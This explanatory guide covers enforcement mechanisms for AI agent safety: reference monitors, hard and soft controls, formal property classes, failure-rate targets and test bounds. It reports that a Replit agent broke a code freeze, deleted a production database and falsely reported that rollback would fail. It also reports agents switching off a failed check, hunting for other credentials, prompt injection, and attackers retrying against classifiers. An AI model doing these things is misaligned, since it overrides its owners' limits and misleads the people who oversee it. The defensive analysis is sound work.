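# How to choose enforcement mechanisms for the safety properties of AI systems

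## What it means to enforce a property of an AI system

Enforcing a property of an AI system means making the system follow a stated rule for as long as it runs. The rule might be that a customer-service program never refunds more than a fixed sum, or that a coding assistant never alters live data. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, meaning that some specified bad thing never happens. An enforcement mechanism is anything that makes the system follow the rule, such as a sentence in its instructions, a check in ordinary code, a person who must approve each step, or a limit built into a chip. The choice of mechanism matters most for agents, which are language models that act in steps by calling tools, because an agent's mistake can change something in the world before anyone has seen it.

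In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing it in plain language, deleted a company's production database, which held live data. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry dates the deletion to 18 July. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent nine days building an application with the agent and had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, the agent received eleven separate warnings in capital letters. It still ran destructive commands, which deleted records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. It then falsely reported that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data by hand, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025).

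Two later analyses attribute the deletion to different causes. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, blames the fact that the prohibition was only a request to the model, which she calls "Pretty Please" enforcement, when a separate program should have been evaluating access rules. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, blame an over-broad configuration that gave the agent write access to production during a development task. The two explanations are compatible, since either a binding prohibition or credentials that could not delete live data would have protected SaaStr's data.

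SaaStr's own account supports both. Development and live use shared a single database, and the agent had direct access to it. The rest is less certain because much of it comes from Lemkin's posts and from the agent's explanation of itself, which included a claim to have panicked. That explanation is generated text and poor evidence of what produced the commands. The evidence for the shared database and the missing barrier does not depend on it.

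Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", and the company changed what the agent could reach. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the split between development and production databases while it was still in beta. Replit's current documentation page, *Development and production*, states that the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. However, if the agent drops a column or a table in the development database, the change still reaches live data when the user publishes, after Replit has warned of the danger and the user has approved. The split addressed only the property "the agent never writes to the production database". It did not enforce the separate property "nothing changes during a freeze", and SaaStr doubted that even the new planning-only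 mode, in which the agent discusses changes without making any, would do so.

### The parts of an AI system

An agent's deletion command passes through several pieces of software and some hardware before it reaches any data. The model generates text from a prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier steps. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It builds the prompt, runs the model's tool calls (structured requests, such as a database query or a refund) and returns the results. An engineer can put an enforcement mechanism at any of these places or in the layers below them.

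| Part | Mechanisms that can sit there | What one could have done in the Replit case |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training; adjustment of the model's internal activations as it runs | Made destructive commands less likely |
| Prompt | Written instructions; examples of good and bad behaviour | Repeated the freeze order, as Lemkin did |
| Harness | Classifiers on text and actions; rules in code; a pause for human approval | Rejected destructive queries before running them |
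| Tools | Narrow functions; restricted accounts | Supplied a database account that can only read |
| Operating system | A sandbox, which limits the files and programs within reach | Kept production credentials out of the agent's environment |
| Network | A list of permitted destinations | Left no route from development to the live database |
| Hardware | Memory protection; attestation, a cryptographic statement of which software is running | Released the database key only to an approved version of the harness |

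A mechanism's position in the system determines what information it can use. A classifier in the harness can compare a proposed command with the user's request. A network filter can use only the destination and the traffic, and a database account with delete rights allows a deletion whether or not the user wanted it. But these lower-level controls are harder to get around, because the harness and every tool depend on them. Engineers often use mechanisms at several positions at once. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, describes a scan of the material that tools return and a check on the actions the model proposes, with a sandbox available as a separate option.

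An enforcement point is a place where software intercepts an action and can stop it. Baracaldo recommends an arrangement from conventional security in which the enforcement point passes the request to a policy engine, a program that fetches written rules from a separate store, evaluates them, and returns allow or deny. Linux has a similar design. Its kernel contains hooks, which are function calls at security-relevant places, and an administrator can attach different security modules to them. The system's owner can then change a rule without rewriting the application. More importantly, she can list the enforcement points and look for actions that bypass all of them.

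### Hard and soft enforcement

Baracaldo also distinguishes hard from soft enforcement. Hard enforcement uses a deterministic mechanism outside the model, which returns the same result for the same input regardless of what the model outputs. Soft enforcement relies on a learned model to determine whether the property is respected, so compliance is only probable. Prompt instructions, training, and a second language model that reviews the agent's plans are all forms of soft enforcement.

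Wang and colleagues contrast checking a fixed rule with relying on a language model's judgment. A computer can instantly and conclusively check a rule that permits file reads only inside the project folder. But a language model's judgment of whether reading the system's password file is relevant to fixing a web application depends on a guess about the user's environment and tolerance for risk, and an attacker can influence that guess.

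A hard mechanism applies its rule consistently, so if the rule is bad, the mechanism will be wrong every time. This matters for systems that mix the two kinds. In Conseca, a research system that Baracaldo discusses, a language model writes a policy for each task and a deterministic program enforces it. The enforcement is hard, but the program also enforces any mistakes in the policy. Human approval is also a mixture, because code can guarantee that the agent waits for an answer but nothing guarantees that the person reads the question.

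Product descriptions can blur the distinction. Wang and colleagues examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 14 let users specify policies, 15 ask for approval at runtime and 16 let users configure boundaries such as permitted directories. But production systems use natural-language policies by default, and the agent interprets these for itself, so they conclude that enforcement reduces to self-compliance. SaaStr was relying on the agent's self-compliance during the freeze.

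Baracaldo advises using hard enforcement wherever the definition of the property allows it and treating instructions as guidance. Some properties, such as not flattering the user, are too fuzzy for any deterministic test, so soft enforcement is the best available.

### The reference monitor

Security engineers worked out what a hard mechanism needs long before language models existed. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes the work of a panel convened for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of these users could write and run their own programs, and the panel assumed that one of them might be malicious, so protection could not depend on the programs behaving well. Anyone deploying an agent is in much the same position, with the model in place of the user's program.

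The panel proposed the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of authorised kinds of access. The list forms a matrix, with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource and the permitted operations in the cells. For SaaStr, the cell for the agent and the production database should have contained only "read".

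Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must always be invoked. If some programs run with the check suspended, they become part of the security apparatus and need the same scrutiny as the monitor.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that someone can alter provides no assurance.
- It must be small enough to verify. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates this with being capable of proof, because otherwise nobody can know that the other two requirements hold.

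He applied them to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the monitor was not always invoked. The operating system as a whole did not qualify as a monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and outsiders had already penetrated it in several exercises.

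Agent systems can have each of these faults. If a harness checks every call to its database tool but also offers an unrestricted command line, the agent can bypass the monitor. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent's deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with the check switched off. The default rules in Claude Code's auto mode block changes to the agent's own permission settings. This is an attempt at tamper-proofing, although a learned classifier applies the rules. That classifier could not meet the third requirement in any case, because nobody can yet prove how a large language model will behave on all inputs. Ordinary code can come much closer to meeting it. *Agenra* (2026) presents a monitor for tool calls whose core functions have machine-checked proofs. The monitor is designed to block violations of the installed policy even when the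 agent proposes them deliberately.

*ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for industrial maintenance agents, calls a deterministic policy outside the model the dominant defence pattern for agents. However, the guarantee covers only what the policy specifies. Agenra cannot enforce a rule that its policy lacks, and if a compromised address book returns the wrong recipient, the monitor will correctly apply its rule to the wrong address. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports the same limit in an experiment with a file-management agent. Its monitor allowed no deletions outside the permitted scope in 1,350 sandbox trials, but files inside the scope were lost in 31 of 42 further trials that tested misuse of the agent's legitimate authority. The paper presents the first result as evidence that the code is correct and explicitly says it is not an estimate of robustness.

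More complete rules would not fully solve this problem. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor that sits on the host computer and examines traffic in both directions, observes that authorisation often depends on intent that the monitor cannot specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or block must then err towards blocking legitimate work or allowing attacks.

### Where forbidden actions come from

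Anthropic's account of auto mode distinguishes four sources of dangerous actions. One is an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges what its action will affect, for instance by treating a shared resource as a test copy. Another is overeager help, in which the agent works towards the user's goal but exceeds what the user authorised. One agent in the log hit an authentication error and began searching for other credentials instead of asking. These two sources can be hard to separate. Anthropic attributes a deletion of remote code branches to overeagerness even though it began with a misinterpreted instruction.

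Prompt injection is text that someone plants in material the model reads, such as a web page or a file, to redirect the model. The remaining source is a model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, but that described only its models at the time, and a control meant to last should not assume it will stay true.

A hard block on the action works the same way against all four, whereas soft mechanisms do not. A clearer instruction may well prevent an honest mistake, but injected text reaches the model through the same prompt as the instruction, and the model cannot reliably tell from the content alone whether a claim of authority is genuine. An attacker can also keep searching for inputs that a classifier gets wrong, so a low failure rate in everyday use is weak evidence of how well it will withstand attacks. A model with its own goal might try to persuade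 a reviewer to approve its actions. Anthropic guards against this by showing the classifier only the user's messages and the proposed actions, not the agent's explanations.

The public record does not establish which source caused the Replit deletion. Nobody has reported an injection, and both a mistake and overeager help fit the facts. A read-only account would have stopped the deletion in either case.

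An engineer choosing mechanisms for a new system first states the property in a form that can be checked, sets the failure rate the owner can tolerate, and estimates the burden each control would impose. The engineer then studies the mechanisms: prompts and training, classifiers, rules in code, the separation of untrusted data from the agent's decisions, sandboxes and credentials, human approval, and hardware. Finally, the engineer combines controls, tests whether the combination enforces the property, and chooses the full set for the system.

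## Stating the property so that a mechanism can enforce it

No program can check the wish "keep customer data safe", because it does not mention any action that a program could recognise. Laws have the same problem. Baracaldo notes that machines cannot currently enforce a framework such as GDPR, the EU's data protection law, until someone breaks it down into separate rules. For a customer-service agent, the wish might become four rules:

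- The agent never changes a customer's bank details.
- After the agent has read a customer's record, it sends nothing outside the company.
- When a customer asks the company to erase their data, the agent eventually erases it.
- A reply to one customer reveals nothing about another.

Each rule concerns the agent's runs. A run is the sequence of actions the agent takes, such as reading a record or issuing a refund. The four rules have different logical forms, and a rule's form determines which mechanisms can guarantee it.

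The rule about sending closely follows an example in Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which writes the rule as a security automaton, a simple machine that moves between states as the program acts. It starts in a "nothing read yet" state and moves to a "file read" state when the program reads a file. The second state has no transition for sending a message, so the monitor stops the program if it tries to send one. However long the run is, the monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file.

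The automaton depends on a complete definition of "send". Schneider warns that a system may contain many ways to send a message, some buried deep inside it, and that the definition must include them all. An agent can send data by email, in a web request, or by writing to a document that outsiders can open. If the engineer lists only the email tool, data can still get out by the other routes even when the automaton works correctly.

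### Safety and liveness

The standard definitions of safety and liveness go back to work by Alpern and Schneider in the 1980s. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), restate them for runs that may be finite or infinite. Let $P(\sigma)$ mean that the run $\sigma$ obeys the property, and let $\sigma' \preceq \tau$ mean that the run $\tau$ begins with the finite sequence $\sigma'$. A property is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

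$$\neg P(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists \sigma' \preceq \sigma : \forall \tau \succeq \sigma' : \neg P(\tau)$$

The rule about sending has this form because once the agent has read a record and then sent a message, nothing it does later makes the run acceptable. The violation happens when the agent sends the message, so a mechanism can act just before then.

A property is a liveness property if every finite run has some continuation that obeys it:

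$$\forall \text{ finite } \sigma : \exists \tau \succeq \sigma : P(\tau)$$

For example, the agent never definitely breaks the erasure rule by delaying, because it could still erase the data later.

Alpern and Schneider also showed that every property is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property. For example, "Verify the customer's identity, then erase their data" combines the safety property that the data is never erased before verification with the liveness property that the data is eventually erased. Separating the two is useful because an agent that does nothing satisfies the safety property, so an owner who writes only prohibitions has not yet required the agent to do its job.

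### What a halting monitor can enforce

Schneider asked which rules a mechanism can enforce if it watches a program's steps and halts the program when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls, reference monitors and most protections in operating systems work this way. His argument has three steps:

1. The monitor has information about only one run, so the rule must judge each run by itself.
2. The monitor has no information about the future. If a run breaks the rule now but a later action would repair it, the monitor must still halt the run, because the program might stop before the repair.
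3. The monitor must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property. It follows that a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties.

This still covers a lot, including ordinary access control and history-based access control (Basin, 2012), where a program's permissions depend on what it has already done. Schneider also showed that several monitors working together enforce all their rules at once. An engineer can therefore write several small rules and enforce each one where the relevant actions occur.

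Most harnesses refuse the forbidden tool call and let the agent continue rather than ending the run. Schneider found that adding this option does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules. It does affect how useful the agent is. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment with agents that carried out customer transactions. A monitor stopped as many as 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents finished under 5% of their tasks correctly and without a violation. When the monitor blocked one forbidden action, they found another way to break the rules. Another system in the survey, Agent-C, constrains the order of tool calls while the model is generating them, so the model produces a permitted call instead of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and task utility rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.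 These are single studies in narrow domains, so they do not show how often either result would occur elsewhere, but they suggest measuring completed tasks as well as blocked actions.

However, a halting monitor cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's counterexample is the rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a violation is permanent once the time has passed, but time keeps passing after the program halts. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, a monitor can enforce it, because halting the program stops the count. The erasure rule has the same problem if the company gives it a 30-day deadline. The deadline makes the rule a safety property, so a monitor can detect a breach but cannot prevent one by halting the agent.

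### Monitors that hold back or add actions

Ligatti and colleagues studied a stronger kind of monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress actions that the program attempts and insert actions of its own. They require any monitor to be sound, which means that the actions it lets through always obey the property. They also require it to be transparent, which means that it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the property, so it can't simply block everything.

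Suppose the company requires an audit record for each refund before the next refund begins. A halting monitor cannot enforce this transparently when the refund comes first. The run then contains a refund with no record, so the monitor would have to halt it, even if the agent was about to write the record. An edit automaton can hold the refund while reporting to the agent that it went through. When the agent writes the audit record, the monitor releases both actions. If the agent never writes the record, the monitor never releases the refund. Databases use the same method for transactions.

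The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. An infinite run obeys such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings obey it. An acceptable run therefore keeps returning to points where the run so far obeys the property, and at each of these points the monitor can release what it has been holding. Renewal properties include every safety property, some liveness properties, and some properties that are neither.

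Some rules still fall outside the class. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. If the program always opens a new resource before closing the previous one, some resource is always open, and the monitor would hold back the program's actions forever. An agent with overlapping erasure requests could create the same situation. The rule becomes enforceable if there is only one resource, which is a reason to make an agent finish one request before it starts another.

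Holding back actions also fails when the agent needs an action's real effect before it can continue. For example, a monitor cannot wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send the email. It also cannot insert an action that requires a secret key it lacks. Replit's separate development database avoids the first problem because the agent can work on a copy, and its changes can wait until the user publishes them.

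### Why secrecy compares several runs

The log of a single conversation is not enough to check the rule that a reply to one customer reveals nothing about another. Suppose the agent tells Ana that her claim will take three weeks. This reveals something about Ben's record only if a different record for Ben would have led to a different answer, and the log contains only the answer Ana received.

An exact statement of the rule therefore mentions two runs. For a system without randomness, it can take this form:

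$$\forall \sigma, \tau : \mathrm{in}(\sigma) = \mathrm{in}(\tau) \Rightarrow \mathrm{out}(\sigma) = \mathrm{out}(\tau)$$

Here $\mathrm{in}$ stands for all inputs except Ben's record, and $\mathrm{out}$ stands for everything Ana can observe. Computer scientists call this property noninterference. For a language model that chooses its words partly at random, we have to compare the probabilities of different replies.

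Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty in 2008 for rules about the whole collection of runs a system can produce. Their examples include secure information flow and service level agreements, which may limit average response time. A rule that customers with identical claims must receive the same decision, whatever their names, would also be a hyperproperty. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues point out in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) that standard temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, can refer to only one run at a time. Their language, HyperLTL, can refer to several, so it can express many secrecy rules precisely. But a monitor that watches only one run still lacks the information to check them.

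Blocking can create a leak. Schneider showed that ruling out some runs never breaks a safety property but can break a secrecy rule. If a monitor stops Ana's reply only when Ben's record contains a fraud warning, Ana can learn about the warning from the missing reply.

The usual solution is to enforce a stricter safety property that implies secrecy. If the agent that serves Ana has no access to Ben's record, including through stored memory, its reply cannot depend on that record. A less drastic approach is to track which data has influenced each action, as information-flow systems do. Either approach will forbid some harmless runs, so the owner has to decide whether the guarantee is worth the lost functions.

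### Concrete and fuzzy definitions

The theory so far assumes that someone can say exactly which runs are acceptable. Often nobody can. Baracaldo arranges policies on a grid, with one axis running from fuzzy to concrete definitions and the other from soft to hard enforcement. She uses five example policies:

| Policy | Definition | Enforcement that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Block words on a forbidden list | Concrete | Hard: a text match in code |
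| Prevent hateful speech | Fuzzy | Soft: a classifier trained to detect it |
| Remove US social security numbers and names | Concrete | Hard: pattern matching, with looser matching as a supplement |
| Prevent sycophancy, such as flattering the user | Fuzzy | Soft: adjustment of the model's activations |
| Restrict access to a database | Concrete | Hard: formal access rules at enforcement points |

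Baracaldo's warning about "Pretty Please" enforcement applies to the three concrete policies, since a hard mechanism is available for each. Developers can put any rule they can word into a prompt, which gives the impression that the prompt enforces all of them. She thinks developers choose prompts over available hard mechanisms because prompts are so easy to use. Yet she cites evidence that even an ordinary error, such as a missing file, can lead an agent to take unauthorised actions.

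Concrete definitions also help when rules conflict. One of Baracaldo's examples is an agent that must not send email but must alert an emergency contact if a user is at risk of self-harm. If both rules are written in a formal language, software can detect the conflict and apply a stated order of priority. Tools that handle rules in ordinary language often choose a rule by its similarity to the user's request, which is a weak basis for deciding what to do in an emergency.

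The grid is a good guide to when a prompt is inadequate, but it leaves out the distinctions drawn by Schneider and by Ligatti and colleagues. A property can have a concrete definition even though no monitor can enforce it. Noninterference and the rule that every request eventually gets an answer both have exact mathematical definitions, but no hard check exists for either.

Replacing a fuzzy property with a concrete proxy makes hard enforcement possible, but the guarantee covers only the proxy. For example, a word list can serve as a proxy for hateful speech. Code can block every word on the list without fail, but a user can still receive a hateful message made up entirely of ordinary words. The same list will also block a customer who quotes the abuse she wants to report. A zero failure rate at blocking listed words therefore doesn't measure how much hateful speech gets through.

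Even Baracaldo's example of removing names is not fully concrete. Social security numbers have a fixed format, but "Rose" and "Mark" are also ordinary words, and a job title and a town can together identify someone who isn't named. A proxy is still worth having if it prevents some of the harm with little effort. The owner should record the proxy as a separate property and measure the original property against human judgements of real cases.

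### Errors in translating rules into formal language

Writing formal rules takes expertise, so developers may ask a language model to translate them from ordinary language. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models do a similar task, translating descriptions of simple planning problems, such as stacking blocks or moving balls between rooms, into PDDL. PDDL is a formal language for stating a starting situation and a goal so that conventional software can find a plan. The test converted each translation and a reference answer into graphs and checked whether they described the same problem.

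Software could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations and solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% were semantically correct. Gemma 2 27B, the best model after additional training on the task, reached 34.2%. Checking only that the output runs would therefore have missed most of the errors.

These figures do not directly measure how often a model would mistranslate a safety rule. The tasks came from three toy domains, and the models date from 2024. In a large share of the errors, the model added type declarations that the supplied domain did not use, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored these errors. A model can make this mistake and still translate the goal itself correctly.

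More recent results are mixed. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini up to two chances to repair each translation. On problems from Planetarium, 26.7% of its final answers were semantically correct without a worked example in the prompt, and 41.7% with one. On another benchmark, AutoPlanBench, the figures were 84.2% and 71.4%. AutoPlanBench's descriptions come from templates that closely follow the formal answer, which may explain much of the difference between the benchmarks, since Zuo and colleagues found abstract descriptions especially hard. Rosa and colleagues report the same general pattern for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, with automated checks often accepting translations that do not match the reference. A mismatch is not always an error, though, because two different encodings can both be faithful to the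 description.

Asking a model to review the translation did not solve the problem. Rosa and colleagues' model reviewer agreed with human judgement on 13 of 24 translations. It accepted three of the seven unfaithful translations and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. The sample is small, but these results don't support letting such a reviewer approve a security rule by itself.

Dantas and colleagues explain that if a formal rule fails to express what its owner meant, a verification program can correctly report no violations while the agent does what the owner wanted to prevent. Asking the user to clarify ambiguous requirements reduces translation errors but does not eliminate them. The same danger exists when a model drafts access rules in Cedar, a language for authorisation policies.

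A person should therefore read the formal rule before it goes into use. This is feasible because a rule is usually short and changes far less often than the agent acts. Schneider recommends deriving consequences from the rule and running it on test scenarios. For the rule about sending, the engineer could list runs that the monitor should allow and runs that it should stop, including one for each way of sending data, and run the automaton on them.

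### Eight properties and their strongest guarantees

For a customer-service agent, the guarantees in the table hold only if the mechanism covers every way the agent can take the action and the agent cannot alter the mechanism.

| Property | Class | Strongest guarantee available |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never changes bank details | Safety | Hard: block the action, or give the agent an account without that permission |
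| The agent sends nothing outside after reading a customer record | Safety, dependent on history | Hard: a monitor that remembers whether a read has occurred |
| Refunds never exceed a fixed daily total | Safety, with a running sum | Hard: a monitor that keeps one count for all sessions |
| Each refund has an audit record before the next refund begins | Renewal; neither safety nor liveness | Hard, if the monitor can hold the refund back until the record exists |
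| The agent eventually carries out every erasure request | Liveness | None from halting; other software can retry the request or refer it to a person |
| No customer waits more than 60 seconds for access | Safety, dependent on time | None from halting; the owner needs enough capacity and a fallback service |
| A reply reveals nothing about other customers | Hyperproperty | No exact check on one run; hard enforcement of a stricter rule that denies access to their records |
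| The agent does not flatter the user | Fuzzy, so no exact class | Soft: training or a classifier, with a measured failure rate |

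## Setting the failure rate and counting the cost

Hard mechanisms can fail too, for example when an administrator gives a database account the wrong rights or a programmer leaves one tool outside the monitor. Before comparing mechanisms, the owner has to decide how many failures would be tolerable. The basic measure is the failure rate per demand, which is the probability that a control fails when it is needed.

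A demand on a control is an attempt at the action the control forbids, so most tool calls are not demands. Suppose a company forbids its coding agent to delete live data. The agent makes 200,000 tool calls a year, and about 20 of them are attempts to do so. Each successful deletion would cost the company $10,000 in repairs and lost business. These figures are invented, but a real owner would need to estimate each one.

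### From harm to a tolerable rate

Let $D$ be the number of demands a year, $H$ the harm per failure, $p$ the failure rate per demand and $L$ the expected yearly loss that the owner will accept. The expected loss is $D \times p \times H$, so the control must satisfy:

$$p \le \frac{L}{D \times H}$$

If the company accepts an expected loss of $200 a year, the limit is 200 / (20 × 10,000), or 1 in 1,000. That allows one deletion every 50 years on average. An engineer who mistook all 200,000 tool calls for demands would calculate a limit of 1 in 10 million and might reject every affordable control.

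The calculation follows the practice of functional safety, the branch of engineering for protective systems such as emergency shutdowns and railway signals. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. In a guide to the standard, IEC (2004) gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. A hazard analysis determines what the protection must do. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. A risk assessment then determines how reliable the protection must be, based on how bad the injury could be, from a bruise to an amputation, and how often people lift the cover.

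The reliability target applies to everything the protection depends on. For the blade, that means the switch, the circuit, the motor and the brake. For the coding agent, it would include the enforcement point, the policy engine and the stored rules. A policy engine that is wrong once in a million requests is little use if the harness fails to call it for one request in a hundred.

### Safety integrity levels as a scale

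IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels. For protections that face no more than one demand a year, each level corresponds to a range of failure rates per demand. The last two columns of the table are calculations for the coding agent and are not part of the standard.

| Level | Failure rate per demand | Failures at 20 demands a year, at the worst rate in the band | Clean trials needed to support that rate |
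|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 2 a year | 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 years | 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 years | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 years | 30,000 |

The company's limit of 1 in 1,000 is the boundary between levels 2 and 3. A control that misses more than one attempt in ten doesn't qualify for any level.

The number of failures a level allows per year depends on the number of demands. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) calculates that level 4, with one demand a year, means no more than one failure in 10,000 years. With 10,000 demands a year, the same control would fail about once a year. For protections in frequent or continuous use, the standard counts dangerous failures per hour instead, and the limits are 10,000 times smaller. Since a year has roughly 10,000 hours, the two scales agree for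 a protection with one demand a year. The coding agent's 20 demands would put its deletion block in the frequent-use category, so an engineer who calls the block "level 3" is using the scale only as an analogy.

When one system carries out several safety functions, IEC 61508 applies the strictest level to the whole system unless the functions are sufficiently independent. This is a good reason to keep the deletion block out of a large harness that also checks the agent's tone, because otherwise all the code they share has to meet the target for deletions.

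### Why the levels do not carry over to learned components

To claim a level, developers must also follow development methods that become more rigorous as the level rises. They need these methods because design mistakes, unlike wear in parts, do not occur at random. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) repeats the standard's definition of a systematic failure as one that has a definite cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or something similar. Developers usually avoid such failures in software by specifying what each part should do and checking the code against the specification.

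A learned model has no complete specification to check it against. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), which examines the adaptation of IEC 61508 for cars, points out that training data are inherently incomplete and that developers know in advance that a learned component will sometimes fail. ISO/IEC adds that a model that keeps learning in use drifts from the behaviour that testers checked. Replacing an agent's model with a newer one creates the same problem, but the change is sudden.

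Functional safety standards have been slow to address AI. *AI at work* (2021) reported that IEC 61508 did not yet address AI systems, and that a 2020 report on trustworthy AI relied on conventional protections, such as light barriers, for safety-critical functions. In 2024 ISO/IEC wrote that mature functional safety standards did not address AI and that some explicitly forbade it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a volume of application examples, was still a committee draft when voting closed on 11 April 2026.

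Researchers have tried to give learned components a numerical target. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) adapts a method for safety-critical sensors that calculates an acceptable probability of dangerous output from a limit on dangerous failures per hour and the rate of requests. This is similar to the calculation for the coding agent, but the paper's example is a component that estimates the distance to an object, with outputs that follow a normal distribution. An agent's commands have no such scale, since a command that differs from a safe one by a single character can delete a database.

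The standard also did not cover precautions against unauthorised people who interfere with a protective system, according to IEC's 2004 guide. This is a serious omission for an agent that reads email from strangers.

The levels remain useful for the conventional software and hardware around a model, such as a database account without delete rights. An engineer can assign the strict target to these components and treat the model's own good behaviour as extra protection.

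### What testing can establish

Suppose testers stage $n$ deletion attempts and the control stops all of them. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of this clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. A claim of 1 in 1,000 therefore needs 3,000 clean trials, or about 4,600 for 99% confidence. If one trial fails, the testers need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim at 95%. If they repair the fault, they can't count the earlier trials, because those trials tested a different control.

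Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and they have found several ways to misread it. The rule gives an upper bound, which can be well above the true rate. After 30 clean trials the bound is 1 in 10, even for a control that never fails. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can suggest an unobserved side effect is more frequent than it really is. The rule also applies separately to each subgroup. If the testers divide 3,000 trials equally among ten ways of deleting data, the 300 trials for each way support a claim of only 1 in 100 for that way.

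When a trial records no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. The agent in the Replit case gave a false report about whether a rollback would work, so a test that relies on the agent's account could count a deletion as a success. The testers should inspect the database after each trial.

The trials must also resemble real demands. At 20 demands a year, the company would wait 150 years for 3,000 real ones, so the testers have to invent most of them. If they write 30 attempts and reword each a hundred times, the result is closer to 30 independent trials than to 3,000. They learn nothing new about a deterministic check by repeating an identical input. The 1,350 clean trials in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* would support a claimed failure rate of about 1 in 450 only if they were a random sample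 of real demands.

Testing cannot show that software meets the failure rates aviation requires. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered software that should fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule above, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take 340 years. Combining several programs with modest failure rates does not solve the problem, because multiplying the rates is valid only if the programs fail independently, and testing cannot establish independence to the necessary precision.

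Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record predicts. Suppose we begin by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely. After $n$ clean demands, the probability that the next $m$ will also be clean is:

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 3,000 clean trials, the probability that the coding agent's next 20 demands will all be clean is about 99%. For the next 3,000 demands, it is only about 50%. Claiming much more than this requires other evidence, such as a proof of the code or a design simple enough to inspect completely. For most owners, this means choosing a target they can test or using a mechanism that someone can verify by other means.

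### Repeated attempts

The bound from testing assumes that real demands are like the test trials. An attacker can choose different ones and can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. At 1 in 1,000 per attempt, the chance is still almost 10%.

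Dantas and colleagues discuss LlamaFirewall, a set of defences that Meta uses in production. It reduced the success rate of attacks by 90%, to 1.75%. At that rate, an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. An attacker who learns from refusals will do better than it predicts. Repeating a refused request doesn't help against a rule in code, but an action that the rule misses will work every time, on every system with the same rule. A model may refuse a request once and accept it later because its output is partly random. The engineer should therefore set a separate target for attacks, such as the probability that a skilled attacker succeeds within 100 attempts, and test it with people who can adapt. Ending the session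 after a few refusals also helps because it reduces $k$.

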